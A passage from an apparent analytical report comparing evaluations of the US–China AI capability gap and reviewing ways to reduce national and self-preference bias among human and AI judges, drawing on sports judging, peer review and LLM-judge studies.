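CAISI had also changed the suite between the two reports, dropping ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done so badly. Without that test, GPT-5.5's average lead over V4 Pro across the remaining domains falls from 20.0 points to 16.8, so part of the shorter lag may reflect the new suite. The change reduced the measured American lead, which one would not expect from an agency trying to exaggerate it. Still, fixing the suite before each report prevents CAISI from picking tests to suit that report's results, but it doesn't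 make two reports comparable.

### Chinese assessments of foreign models

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, has its own benchmark programme, Fangsheng. The best-known recent comparison from someone connected with CAICT is much less precise than CAISI's. CAICT's former president, Yu Xiaohui, said Chinese models were "broadly comparable with leading overseas rivals in basic capabilities", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Yu added that they could have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks but were weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

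Yu's second point fits CAISI's results fairly well. V4 Pro was close to the American models in mathematics and science, but far behind on PortBench, where success depends on using tools over a long task. But Yu gave an opinion in an interview and no scores, so readers can't recalculate it with other weights, as they can with CAISI's table (see above).

China Daily is a state newspaper, and its article mostly reports good news for Chinese developers. It quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months, close to the figure that CAISI derived from DeepSeek's results. Other Chinese sources have published unfavourable results. SuperCLUE put an OpenAI model first in science and technology in 2024, and the Hong Kong group found a clear American lead on hard problems. In December 2026, Huxiu reported in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* that every Chinese model had fallen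 out of the top ten on the Artificial Analysis index, and asked whether the gap had widened again. Chinese publishers evidently don't have to praise Chinese models, though a business news site has more freedom than a ministry's institute.

### Months, points and percentages

Evaluators express the American lead in units that don't convert into one another. The estimates below also cover different dates and models.

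| Evaluator | Date of the comparison | Chinese models compared | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | The best at each time | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | The best | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| scaling01, from Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
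| scaling01, from the Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | September 2026 | The best | About 3% |
| Artificial Analysis | December 2026 | MiniMax-M4 | 18 points |

Taken alone, the percentages in this table would suggest that the race was nearly over. Stanford University's AI Index said in 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed" (Business Today, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, it was about 3%.

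A percentage lead is meaningful only if the scale has a natural zero. Test scores have one, because a model can get no answers right, but Arena's ratings don't, and the AI Index calculated its percentage from those ratings in 2025. If the 2.7% also refers to ratings of about 1,500, the lead is about 40 points, which means an expected win rate of 56%. On Arena's November list, 40 points would be more than the gap between first and tenth place. Adding 1,000 points to every rating wouldn't change any expected result, but it would shrink the lead from 2.7% to 1.6%.

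Percentage scores can also mislead. On SMT 2025, CAISI measured 96% for V4 Pro and 99% for GPT-5.5. The gap is three percentage points, but V4 Pro got four problems in a hundred wrong and GPT-5.5 only one. On an index made up of such tests, a three-point gap could hide a large difference in reliability, though it might mean very little on a harder test.

The two evaluators who used ordinary scores in autumn 2026 found very different gaps. Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of 3%, its record low, in early October. Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index at the end of the month. According to Huxiu's figures, the best American model scored 58 points and the best Chinese one 12 points lower, a gap of 21%.

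The new index had changed in ways that probably hurt Chinese models. Tests with private questions or answers now made up 60% of it, up from 45%, and four tests of complex agent work made up 55%. When the index launched, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the test of scientific research and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%. Huxiu takes this gap as proof that the old tests overstated the ability of models trained to pass exams, but the new tests are both more private and more difficult, so the scores can't show which change mattered.

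Changes to the index also limit what its past scores can show. The American lead was 4 points in January, 12 in October and 18 in December, but only the October and December figures come from the new version. In the roughly six weeks between them, the best American score rose 7 points to 65 (Claude Fable 5.2), while the best Chinese score rose 1 point to 47. This is good evidence that the gap widened late in the year. The earlier increase mixes the effects of new models and new tests.

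Months avoid the problem of an arbitrary zero and raise another. A lag in months is roughly the gap in capability divided by the leader's speed:

lag in months ≈ gap in points / points the leader gains per month

On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro was 460 points behind the frontier. The frontier had taken about eight months to gain that much, or about 58 points a month. If American models started improving twice as fast, a Chinese model could stay 460 points behind while its lag fell to four months, because the leader had sped up.

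The index matters at least as much as the unit. scaling01 used the same method to estimate Kimi K3's lag on two indexes and got about a month and a half on Artificial Analysis's index and about five months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Artificial Analysis's index at that time gave 58% of its weight to agents and shorter programming tasks. Epoch AI's index uses item response theory to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how well it separates models. scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index from the few results available, so that score was provisional.

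Another way to measure the gap is to forecast how long the follower will need to catch up. Kimi K3 was already about 6 months behind the American frontier on the trend lines for Epoch AI's index, while a forecast by scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview about 11 months after its release. Both figures compare Chinese and American models in the same month, and a journalist could quote either as "the gap".

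Some figures cited as estimates of the national gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, not countries. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, according to The Decoder. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed, so these figures are often a fair approximation of the national gap. But a strong open-weight model from an American company would shorten the lag without any progress in China.

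Grading probably contributes little to any of these differences. The largest test of office work in the Artificial Analysis index uses only AI judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Suppose all three judges favoured every American model by 6.7 percentage points, the average family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured. This would add about 47 points to an American model's rating on the test. The index divides such ratings by 2,000 and gives the test a weight of 15%, so the model's overall score would rise by

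(47 / 2,000) × 15 ≈ 0.35 points

AI judges also help grade other parts of the index, mostly against tests, rubrics or known answers, which leaves less room for subjective preference. Even an effect several times this size would be small compared with an 18-point lead.

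## Hiding the maker's name from the judge

Evaluators can hide names in two ways to reduce favouritism in grading. Blinding hides the maker's identity from the judge, while judge anonymity hides from the public which judge gave which score. The French site compar:IA blinds its voters. A skating federation couldn't blind its judges, because they have to watch the skater, so it tried anonymity.

### Anonymous judges in figure skating

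After the vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union kept publishing marks but stopped showing which judge gave each one. It argued that this would disrupt deals, because a judge under pressure from a national federation could promise a vote and then break the promise without the federation finding out. Opponents replied that nobody else could check how a judge had voted either. The US federation kept naming the judges at its own national competitions.

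The reform also stopped outsiders from comparing the marks of judges on the same panel. Zitzewitz could still compare a skater's scores from panels with and without a judge from the skater's country, because this requires knowing who sat on each panel but not who gave which mark. At major championships the ISU listed the judges as its own representatives and left out their countries, so Zitzewitz took most of their nationalities from other events.

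Before the scandal, having a compatriot on the panel added 0.053 points to a competitor's score on a 12-point scale. In the first two seasons of anonymous marks, it added 0.064 points, about 20% more. Both estimates are imprecise. If their errors are independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.10 to +0.12 points, so the advantage could have disappeared or more than tripled. The average panel had also grown from 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have diluted each judge's influence.

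Later data give stronger evidence that the bias survived. In Zitzewitz's larger sample from 2003 to 2009, in which all marks were anonymous, the advantage was statistically significant and, relative to the differences between skaters, about as large as in the first anonymous seasons. Anonymity clearly didn't remove the bias, though nobody can say whether it made the bias larger or smaller.

Zitzewitz argues that anonymity hinders honest outsiders as well as dishonest insiders. The ISU promised to monitor its judges internally, but an organisation that alone holds the data has less reason to examine it closely than competing journalists and statisticians do.

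In 2016 the national federations voted almost unanimously to name the judges again. The ISU told BuzzFeed News that the change made it possible "to trace not only the quality of judging, but also any bias". Reporters soon used the published marks to measure bias, but this did not end it. Of the 27 judges they flagged, 16 were still due to judge at the 2018 Olympics, and the bias was still there in 2026.

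If an AI institute publishes only the average of its graders' scores, outsiders can't compare how an American and a Chinese grader scored the same answer. Skating fans had the same problem with judges' scores between 2002 and 2016. The institute could fix this without naming anyone by publishing each grader's scores with a code number and the grader's country.

### Blind review at scientific journals

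Much of the evidence on blinding comes from scientific journals, which ask other researchers to review a paper before publication. From 2019 to 2022, the journal *Functional Ecology* ran a randomised trial on every research paper it received. Authors had to submit their papers without names, and the journal added a title page with the authors' details to a randomly chosen half. Of 3,739 submissions, 1,432 went out for review, according to *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds a three-year trial* (2023).

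Authors from wealthier countries got higher scores and more invitations to revise their papers when reviewers could see the names, but authors from rich and poor countries did about equally well when the names were hidden. Fox (2023), in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias*, adds that authors from poorer countries got similar reviews either way. Reviewers evidently favored authors from rich countries rather than penalizing those from poor ones. The same pattern appeared when comparing countries with high and low proficiency in English. Hiding names made no difference to how men and women fared.

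Blinding worked even though it often failed to hide the authors. About 60% of the blinded reviewers said they knew or suspected who had written a paper, and 90% of their guesses were at least partly right. So roughly half had some idea who the author was, from clues such as the study site, the species or the references. The trial may therefore understate the effect of complete blinding.

However, the trial doesn't show that reviewers favoured their own countries. Fox suspects that prestige is the cause, and a reviewer in Brazil might be as impressed by an Oxford address as a reviewer in London. Prestige could also distort a ranking of AI models without any origin bias, if graders everywhere expect good work from OpenAI.

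Link (1998), in *US and Non-US Submissions*, comes closer to origin bias by separating reviewers by country. The data cover all original submissions to the medical journal *Gastroenterology* in 1995 and 1996. American and foreign reviewers gave almost identical verdicts on foreign papers, so neither group was stricter in general. But American reviewers recommended accepting American papers significantly more often than foreign reviewers did, and this interaction between the reviewer's origin and the paper's origin is what defines origin bias. However, editors chose the reviewers for each paper, and sending the better American papers to Americans would have produced the same result. Link also didn't test whether blinding would help.

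The American Heart Association's annual meeting provides a much larger before-and-after comparison, with an average of 13,455 abstracts a year. *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance* (2006) gives the acceptance rates for the two years when reviewers saw names and institutions and the three years when they didn't.

| Abstracts from | Names shown (2000–2001) | Names hidden (2002–2004) |
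|---|---|---|
| United States | 40.8% | 33.4% |
| Other countries | 22.6% | 23.7% |
| Gap | 18.2 points | 9.7 points |

Blinding roughly halved the American lead. As at *Functional Ecology*, most of the change came from worse results for the favoured group. The remaining 9.7-point lead could reflect better American research, or reviewers who recognised American work without a name on it. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes between the two periods may also have contributed.

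Other experiments have found smaller effects. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes a survey in which 899 American professors of public health each rated four abstracts. Changing the authors' affiliation from a low-income to a high-income country made the professors more likely to recommend one of the abstracts to a colleague. The results for the other three were inconclusive, and the country did not affect how strong the professors thought the evidence was.

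Blinding should also be compulsory. *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2022) notes that authors from rich and English-speaking countries, who gain most from showing their names, are the least likely to hide them if they have the choice. A famous AI developer would have the same incentive to show its name.

### The Paris wine tasting of 1976

The best-known blind test between countries took place in Paris on 24 May 1976. Nine French experts tasted four red wines from Bordeaux and six from California without knowing which was which, and scored each from 0 to 20. A Californian wine, the 1973 Stag's Leap Cabernet Sauvignon, came first, which embarrassed French winemakers.

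First place was very insecure. If one judge had given Stag's Leap 15 points instead of 16.5, it would have tied with Château Mouton-Rothschild. *Analysis of a Wine Tasting* (Lindley, 2006) shows that even skilled tasters can often be wrong by as much as 3 points on this scale, twice the change needed. Combining the scores with a Borda count, which awards points according to each judge's ranking, would have put Château Haut-Brion first. *Assessing the Reliability of Blind Wine Tasting* (2012) found poor agreement among the judges on four of the ten white wines they also tasted that year.

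The full list of reds is less favorable to California than the headline. The Bordeaux wines came second, third, fourth and sixth, an average rank of 3.75, while the Californian wines averaged 6.67. The French judges may have preferred French wine because it was better, but they may also have been used to its taste, which hiding the label doesn't change.

The tasting, often cited as proof that blinding defeats national prejudice, would be much better evidence if the judges had also scored the same wines with the labels showing. Ashenfelter and Quandt, in *Analyzing a wine tasting statistically*, use the event to discuss how to design a tasting that supports conclusions about quality. Comparing labelled and unlabelled scores would be an obvious addition to any design meant to measure prejudice.

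### Labels shown to AI judges

Researchers can easily run that comparison with AI judges, because a language model can score the same text again without remembering its first score. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ran it on lists of story ingredients, which had no writing style. They gave ten models 200 one-sentence ingredients, such as a character or an event, and asked each model to pick the 20 most useful. Each model did this 30 times. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

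With no labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models'. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points. But nearly all the other judges also liked Kimi's selections, so its preference was largely deserved. After controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points, effectively zero.

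That figure leaves out two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly every selection one of two neighbouring scores. With them included, the same statistical model gives a significant self-preference of 0.18 points. In a model that lets the effect differ between judges, the average across all ten is not significant, but the judges vary a lot, so the average may hide some that favour themselves and others that do the opposite.

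In the second experiment, each judge scored pairs of selections that it had rated about equally without labels. One selection in each pair was its own and the other was another model's. The instructions now described each selection as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Each selection appeared once with a true label and once with a false one.

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
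|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by 0.43 points, and the true source made almost no difference. (The researchers had matched the selections on the judge's own scores, so the lack of difference between the rows isn't further evidence against self-preference.) All ten judges scored work higher when the label said it was theirs than when it said it wasn't. Compared with no label, six judges raised the scores of "their own" work and lowered those of "other" work, GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of "other" work, and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised those of "its own".

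The labels also affected ordinary text, though less. When the same judges scored research proposals from 1 to 10, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

These labels didn't name a developer or a country, whereas real names carry reputations. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which three commercial judges gave higher scores to text labelled "Claude" and lower scores to text labelled "Gemini". As with the ecology papers, a respected name seems to help regardless of who is judging.

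*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested how an author's stated nationality affects models' ratings of a text. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings across the four models. The statements were shown either with no source or with a stated source that was usually false.

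Average agreement was generally above 90% when no source was given. When the source was "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models, and it fell most in DeepSeek, the Chinese model. DeepSeek's average dropped by 6.2 points across all topics and by 24.4 points on international politics. Grok's dropped by 14.2 points on international politics, and o3-mini's by 2.6.

One example suggests why DeepSeek reacted so strongly. It rated its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". In its reasoning, DeepSeek wrote that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, so the label had changed the standard it applied to the statement. Here DeepSeek treated a supposed compatriot less favourably, but on the war in Gaza it agreed slightly more with supposedly Chinese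 authors.

The study measured agreement with political statements, which is a poor substitute for a mark out of ten, and its nationality labels described people, not AI models. But it also used the models' names, and Grok agreed less with statements on international politics when it was told that DeepSeek had written them. Three of the four models agreed less with statements they were told were their own, whereas the judges in the August 2026 experiment gave higher marks to work labelled as their own. The direction of a label effect is evidently hard to predict, which is a good reason to remove labels instead of trying to correct for them.

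Evaluators who have already used labels can measure their effect on the scores by running the judge again without them. Abboud and colleagues did this by hiding the names of the countries discussed in their models' answers. Claude's scores with the names hidden agreed with its original scores almost as closely (0.97) as when it repeated the task with the names visible (0.99).

### Style as a giveaway

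Hiding the makers' names doesn't remove the bias when judges rate ordinary text. The medical study and the four-family panel both found favouritism even though the judges saw no names. An answer's wording, layout and opinions can all reveal its maker.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tried to remove these clues. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each model then judged its own answers against the others' with the names hidden. DeepSeek-V3 gave itself 73% of the wins when it should have won 66%, while weaker models underrated themselves. A judge was also much more likely to prefer its own wrong answer if it identified that answer as its own when asked separately (a correlation of 0.63).

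The first remedy was to have another model replace two words in each of a judge's answers with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own work less often and were less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. People who compared 500 of the altered answers with the originals found them equally good. The changes affected a judge's verdicts much more when the altered answer was its own than when it came from another model, so lower quality can't be the main reason the judges favoured their own wrong answers less.

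Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to shrink again, but it grew. With the difference in style gone, the judge seems to have relied on which answer matched its own choice. A model that chose option B will recognise and prefer an argument for option B, whoever wrote it.

Some of this may not be self-preference, because the test uses questions the judge got wrong and may be unable to judge. Roytburg and colleagues corrected for this in the same five models. Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own wrong answers by 6 to 8 points, but two smaller judges no longer favoured theirs. On mathematics problems, three Qwen judges kept a significant preference of 8 to 19 points after the correction, and two Llama judges didn't.

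Self-preference disappeared in the August 2026 experiment but persisted in these studies, even though none of them showed the judge a name. Better statistics can't fully explain the difference, because the four-family panel also controlled for quality and strictness. The difference is more likely due to the material being judged. A written answer can contain the judge's own wording and an answer it has committed to, while a set of 20 prepared sentences contains neither.

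A simple program could identify which model had made a story selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Chae and colleagues argue that each judge should therefore have found its own selections most familiar, so familiarity can't be an important cause of self-preference. That conclusion is too strong, because the judges hadn't written the sentences, which may have been about equally predictable to a judge whichever model picked them. The experiment is good evidence that a model's tendency to choose certain story ingredients doesn't cause self-preference, but it provides little evidence about how a judge rates its own prose.

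Taken together, these results most plausibly mean that a label and a familiar text can each shift a score independently. Blinding removes the first effect but leaves most of the second, so it probably helps least when a judge scores models from its own family, whose style is most familiar to it.

### Rewriting answers in a common style

An evaluator could have one model rewrite every answer before judging. This reduced self-preference in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but the style of the rewrite matters. In the paraphrasing experiment, making the rival's answers sound like the judge's made things worse, so the rewriter should at least come from a different model family than the judge.

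Rewriting may also destroy part of what the test is meant to measure. Suppose the two invented models from the first section, Alder and Birch, each write a letter of complaint. Alder earns 6 points for substance and 3 for tone, while Birch earns 7 and 1, so Alder leads by 9 to 8. A third model then rewrites both letters, and each now earns 2 for tone, so Birch leads by 9 to 8. If users want letters they can send, the first result was the right one.

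The same objection applies to any test of how well a model writes in a national language. If Mistral won the French vote because its French was better, rewriting all the answers would have removed the quality that French users were voting for, along with any habits of style they liked for no good reason. To keep the first and remove the second, the evaluator would have to decide which features of style count as quality.

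A rewriter can also correct a model's mistakes or add new ones. Because the rewriter is itself a model with an origin, it may alter answers from its own family less than others and damage them less. Changes like these are easiest to check for in computer code. Mahbub and Feng restyled programs and reran the original tests to make sure they still worked. Afterwards, the judges recognised their own programs less often and judged them more accurately. For maths problems, an evaluator could check that the final answer hasn't changed, but there is no such test for an essay.

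Replacing a few words is therefore safer than a full rewrite, though it removes less of the bias. An evaluator who uses a full rewrite should publish the scores from before and after. If the ranking stays the same, style wasn't deciding it. If the ranking changes, readers can see how much it depends on style, but not whether that effect came from bias or good writing.

### Choices that blinding doesn't reach

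Hiding authors' names from reviewers doesn't hide them from the people who act on the reviews. At *Functional Ecology*, the editors who made the final decisions still knew who the authors were. Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues (2024), in *Editors are biased too*, reanalysed the trial's data and found that, among high-scoring papers, editors were more likely to invite a revision if the first author was a man from a very highly developed country. This held after they controlled for reviewer bias and paper quality. They propose hiding authors' identities from editors as well.

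In AI evaluation, an institute's managers have the editors' role, deciding how to weight the tests and what to publish. They could see the models only as "Model A" and "Model B" until they had fixed the weights, although an expert might recognise a model from its pattern of scores. Fixing the weights before testing any model would be simpler.

The other choices are harder to blind. The engineer who runs a model has to know which one it is to use the developer's recommended settings. The person who writes the questions can fill a test with American tax law or Chinese history without seeing a model's name. A program that checks answers against a key would have given DeepSeek V4 Pro the same marks under any name, so blinding the grader would not have settled whether the model was two months behind or eight. CAISI is instructed to evaluate leading Chinese models, so it has to know where a model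 comes from before deciding to test it.

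## Mixing, trimming and appointing judges

Hiding the maker's name doesn't stop a judge from favouring a familiar style, and it can't be done when the judge has to know whose work it is. An evaluator can still limit how much one biased judge changes the result, usually by dropping extreme scores, changing who appoints the judges, or combining judges from different countries.

### Dropping the highest and lowest scores

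A trimmed mean is the average of the scores left after dropping the highest and lowest. Suppose five judges would honestly give an essay 88, 89, 90, 90 and 91, but one of the two judges at 90 comes from the same country as the model that wrote it and gives 96 instead. The plain mean rises by 1.2 points, from 89.6 to 90.8. The trimmed mean rises by only 0.33, from 89.67 to 90. Trimming removes the 96, but the inflated score still helps the model a little because the 91, which would otherwise have been dropped, now counts.

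The table also includes a case with a smaller bias, a case with two biased judges, and the median, which is the middle score and the most extreme form of trimming.

| What the home side does | Gain in the plain mean | Gain in the trimmed mean | Gain in the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge goes from 90 to 91 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| One judge goes from 90 to 96 | 1.2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Two judges go from 90 to 96 | 2.4 | 2.33 | 1 |

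Trimming limits how much one judge can change the result, because once the home judge's score is the highest, raising it further has no effect. It gives little protection against smaller increases. In the first row, the trimmed mean gains more than the plain mean because each of the three remaining scores counts for a third instead of a fifth. This evens out over many essays, since the home judge's unbiased score will sometimes be the highest or lowest and be trimmed anyway. For a very small bias, the average gain is about the same with or without trimming. This matters for AI judges, whose preference for models from their own family often looks more like a small, steady lean than an occasional extreme score.

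Two judges who cooperate can exceed the ceiling, because trimming removes only one of their scores. Trimming also gives a judge who wants to help a compatriot more reason to seek a vote trade with another judge. With a plain mean, the first and second biased judges each add 1.2 points to the gain, but with a trimmed mean the first adds 0.33 and the second adds 2.0.

Dropping scores at random does not reduce bias. After the 2002 Olympic scandal, the figure skating union began discarding the scores of three of the 12 judges, chosen at random. As Zitzewitz points out, the average of the remaining nine is essentially the average of all 12 plus a random number. Jay Emerson, a Yale statistician, found a case in which that random number changed who won a medal.

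In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) recommend combining AI judges' scores with a version of the median. When each judge gives several scores, say for correctness and clarity, their method finds the point with the smallest total distance from all the judges' scores. They tested it with 13 open-weight judges, deliberately corrupting up to half of the scores. With 30% of the scores corrupted in one of the ways they tested, three small judges combined by this method were more accurate than a single judge nearly 18 times their total size.

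The corruptions were crude, such as scores of zero or numbers far outside the scale. Such failures also occur in practice, because software may record a zero when it can't read a judge's reply. On one set of multilingual prompts, this happened to the smallest judge up to 33% of the time. One such judge can distort a plain average, while the median-type average stays reliable as long as fewer than half the judges fail. Acharya and colleagues found that the plain average is still best for ordinary random error. The median-type average therefore protects well against a broken judge, but the experiments didn't test it on a judge that slightly prefers one country's models.

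### A field test in freeski halfpipe

Trimming might also change how judges behave. In freeski halfpipe, skiers perform tricks in a channel of snow, and each judge gives a run a score out of 100. Until the 2018/19 season, five judges' scores were simply averaged. Competitions then used six judges, or occasionally seven, and dropped the highest and lowest scores. Krumer and colleagues compared 29,383 scores before and after the change.

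Before the change, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than the other judges gave for the same run. Afterwards the difference was 0.125 points and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.319). These figures come from each judge's own scores, including those later dropped, so trimming can't explain the fall, and the judges themselves seem to have become fairer.

A possible reason is embarrassment. The official results cross out the dropped scores, and a judge whose marks for compatriots are regularly crossed out looks bad. But a judge who cares only about helping a compatriot should still give the highest score, since even a dropped score helps a little. It isn't clear from theory alone which motive is stronger.

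The evidence for a real change is weaker than it looks from the two figures. The bias was significant before and insignificant after, but the difference between the two was not itself significant. The bias fell by 0.240 points with a standard error of 0.168, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.57 to a rise of 0.09. It dropped from 0.635 to 0.105 in men's finals but hardly moved in women's finals (0.477 before, 0.468 after). Compatriot judges in women's events still gave the top score in 21.2% of cases, compared with a normal rate of 16.7%.

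The panel also gained a sixth judge, which can by itself shrink the measured bias, but Krumer and colleagues show that this could account for a reduction of at most 20%, and they found a reduction of 66%. From 2019/20 an automatic alert warned the head judge when scores were unusually far apart, which may have restrained some judges. Snowboard halfpipe has always trimmed its scores, so a comparison over the same seasons could show whether judges in the two sports were becoming fairer anyway.

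A national institute might be more careful if a joint report regularly marked its figure as the outlier, because it has a reputation to protect. An AI judge has none and won't become fairer because its scores might be discarded, so for AI judges trimming has only the arithmetic effect shown in the table.

### Who appoints the judges

Appointment affects bias before scoring begins, because it determines who the judges are. Zitzewitz found that ski jumping's international federation picks the least biased judges for events like the Olympics, while skating's national federations pick the most biased. Both sports used the same kind of data on their judges to make these choices.

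Cricket went further and replaced home officials with neutral ones. In a Test match, the longest form of the international game, two umpires decide whether a batsman is out. One of their hardest decisions is leg before wicket (LBW), where the umpire must judge whether a ball that hit the batsman's leg would otherwise have hit the wicket. Until 1994 both umpires came from the home country. From 1994 one had to be neutral, and from 2002 both had to be.

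In *Home bias in officiating*, Sacheti, Gregory-Smith and Paton (2015) used these changes to study 1,000 Test matches played between 1986 and 2012. The last column of the table adjusts for team strength, host country, innings length and other factors.

| Umpires | Matches | LBWs per innings, home team | LBWs per innings, visitors | Home team's adjusted advantage per innings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
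| Two from the home country | 206 | 1.32 | 1.57 | 0.284 fewer LBWs |
| One home, one neutral | 348 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 0.134 fewer LBWs |
| Two neutral | 446 | 1.46 | 1.47 | Not significantly different from zero |

With two home umpires, the home team lost about 19% fewer batsmen to LBW, or roughly one fewer in every three and a half innings. Replacing one of them with a neutral umpire halved the advantage. Better play on familiar pitches can't easily explain this pattern, because it should help the home team equally whoever is umpiring. Crowd pressure can't easily explain it either, because the bias was stronger in the last two innings of a match, when crowds are usually smaller but a decision affects the result more directly.

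It is harder to say that neutrality alone removed the bias, because the 2002 reform also created a central panel of elite umpires who were regularly assessed and could lose their contracts. By 2004, three of the original eight had lost theirs. Television had also just begun to show computer reconstructions of LBW decisions.

However, earlier work by Ringrose, which measured LBWs as a share of all dismissals, found no significant effect of neutral umpires. When Sacheti and colleagues used that measure, their own result was no longer statistically significant. They argue that the measure hides bias, because an umpire who spares home batsmen reduces both LBWs and total dismissals. In football's Champions League, other researchers found that neutral referees still favoured home teams. Referees there make many quick decisions in front of a loud crowd, and being neutral doesn't remove that pressure.

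A single neutral colleague may change a home umpire's decisions. The Hindu's *Does the presence of neutral umpires mitigate bias in cricket?* describes a study of 109,996 decisions, which found that pairs with one neutral umpire gave 14% more discretionary decisions against the home team and 23% fewer against the visitors. Part of this comes from the neutral umpire's own decisions. But *Can Awareness Reduce (and Reverse) Identity-Driven Bias in Judgement?* (Chowdhury, Jewell and Singleton, 2024) cites work by Fernando and George suggesting that home umpires also became less biased when paired with a neutral one.

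When pandemic travel restrictions led cricket to bring back home umpires, Chowdhury and colleagues found that the old bias didn't return. Compared with the neutral umpires just before them, the home umpires leaned towards the visiting side, especially in marginal decisions. By then the history of home bias was well known, and players could have decisions checked with ball-tracking technology. Some stadiums were also empty, which may have removed part of the home advantage.

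This suggests that close scrutiny can achieve much of what neutrality would, though it can also make an honest judge overcorrect. An AI institute that feared being accused of patriotism might choose tests that slightly favor foreign models, and the ranking would still be wrong.

The cricket rule on challenges is probably the easiest part for an AI evaluator to copy. In cricket, a team that loses two challenges in an innings gets no more, which discourages frivolous ones. A developer could similarly see its model's answers and marks, and dispute a limited number of them before a grader from elsewhere. The method works for disputes about grading and about faults in how a model was run. It wouldn't help a developer who thinks the wrong subjects were tested, because no objective measurement can settle that.

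Ski jumping's rule is easy to copy for AI judges. An evaluator could have twenty candidate judges score the same trial set of answers, estimate each one's bias towards its own family and country, and appoint the least biased. The trial set should be large, and a second set should confirm the choice, because the lowest of twenty bias estimates will be partly due to luck. The rule is harder to apply among governments because no international body has the authority to choose which institutes do the testing.

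### What a mixed panel cancels

If no neutral judge is available, judges with opposite loyalties might balance each other. In the earlier two-country example, an American evaluator put the American model 10 points ahead and a Chinese evaluator put it 2 points ahead. A panel of the two would report the average, 6. That is correct if each evaluator favors its own country's model by 4 points. But if the true lead is 3, the American evaluator's bias is 7 and the Chinese evaluator's is 1, so the panel overstates the lead by 3. The panel's error is half the difference between the two biases, so it is zero only when they are equal.

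Averaging judges' scores does not remove a bias they all share, however many judges there are. If two evaluators both prefer long answers, and the American model writes longer ones, both will overrate it and their average score for it will be too high.

Excluding judges from scoring compatriots can be worse than mixing, because a difference in strictness between judges can then change the ranking. In the example, the American evaluator gave the American model 80 and the Chinese model 70, while the Chinese evaluator gave them 76 and 74. If each evaluator scores only the foreign model, the American model gets 76 and the Chinese model 70, again a lead of 6. If the Chinese evaluator were ten points stricter with both models, the American model would get 66 and lose by 4, while the full panel's average would still show it leading by 6. Every judge should score every model, and whoever runs the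 evaluation can then publish the result with and without the scores judges gave to compatriots.

Mixed panels of AI judges became popular after *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) tested a jury of three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere, where the researchers worked. On one set of factual questions, the jury's agreement with human graders was 0.763, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4, the usual judge at the time. The jury cost about an eighth to a seventh as much as GPT-4. GPT-4's score rose to 0.725 when it was told not to overthink the task, so its original instructions accounted for part of the gap.

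The jury also reduced favouritism. On one test, each model that also served as a judge marked itself more generously, relative to human graders, than any other judge did. On another, the gap between a judge's marks and the human marks had a standard deviation across models of 6.1 points for the worst single judge and 2.2 for the jury. These models are now old, but in any jury of three, one judge's preference for itself counts for a third.

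The choice of judges can decide results, as it did for 18.5% of outcomes in the four-family experiment. Awuni and colleagues advise evaluators not to let one candidate's family dominate the panel, and to report how the results change when the panel's members change.

### Ten judges who make the same mistakes

Averaging also reduces random error, but only to the extent that judges make different mistakes. The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong on the same items. With k judges and an average correlation r, the panel is worth

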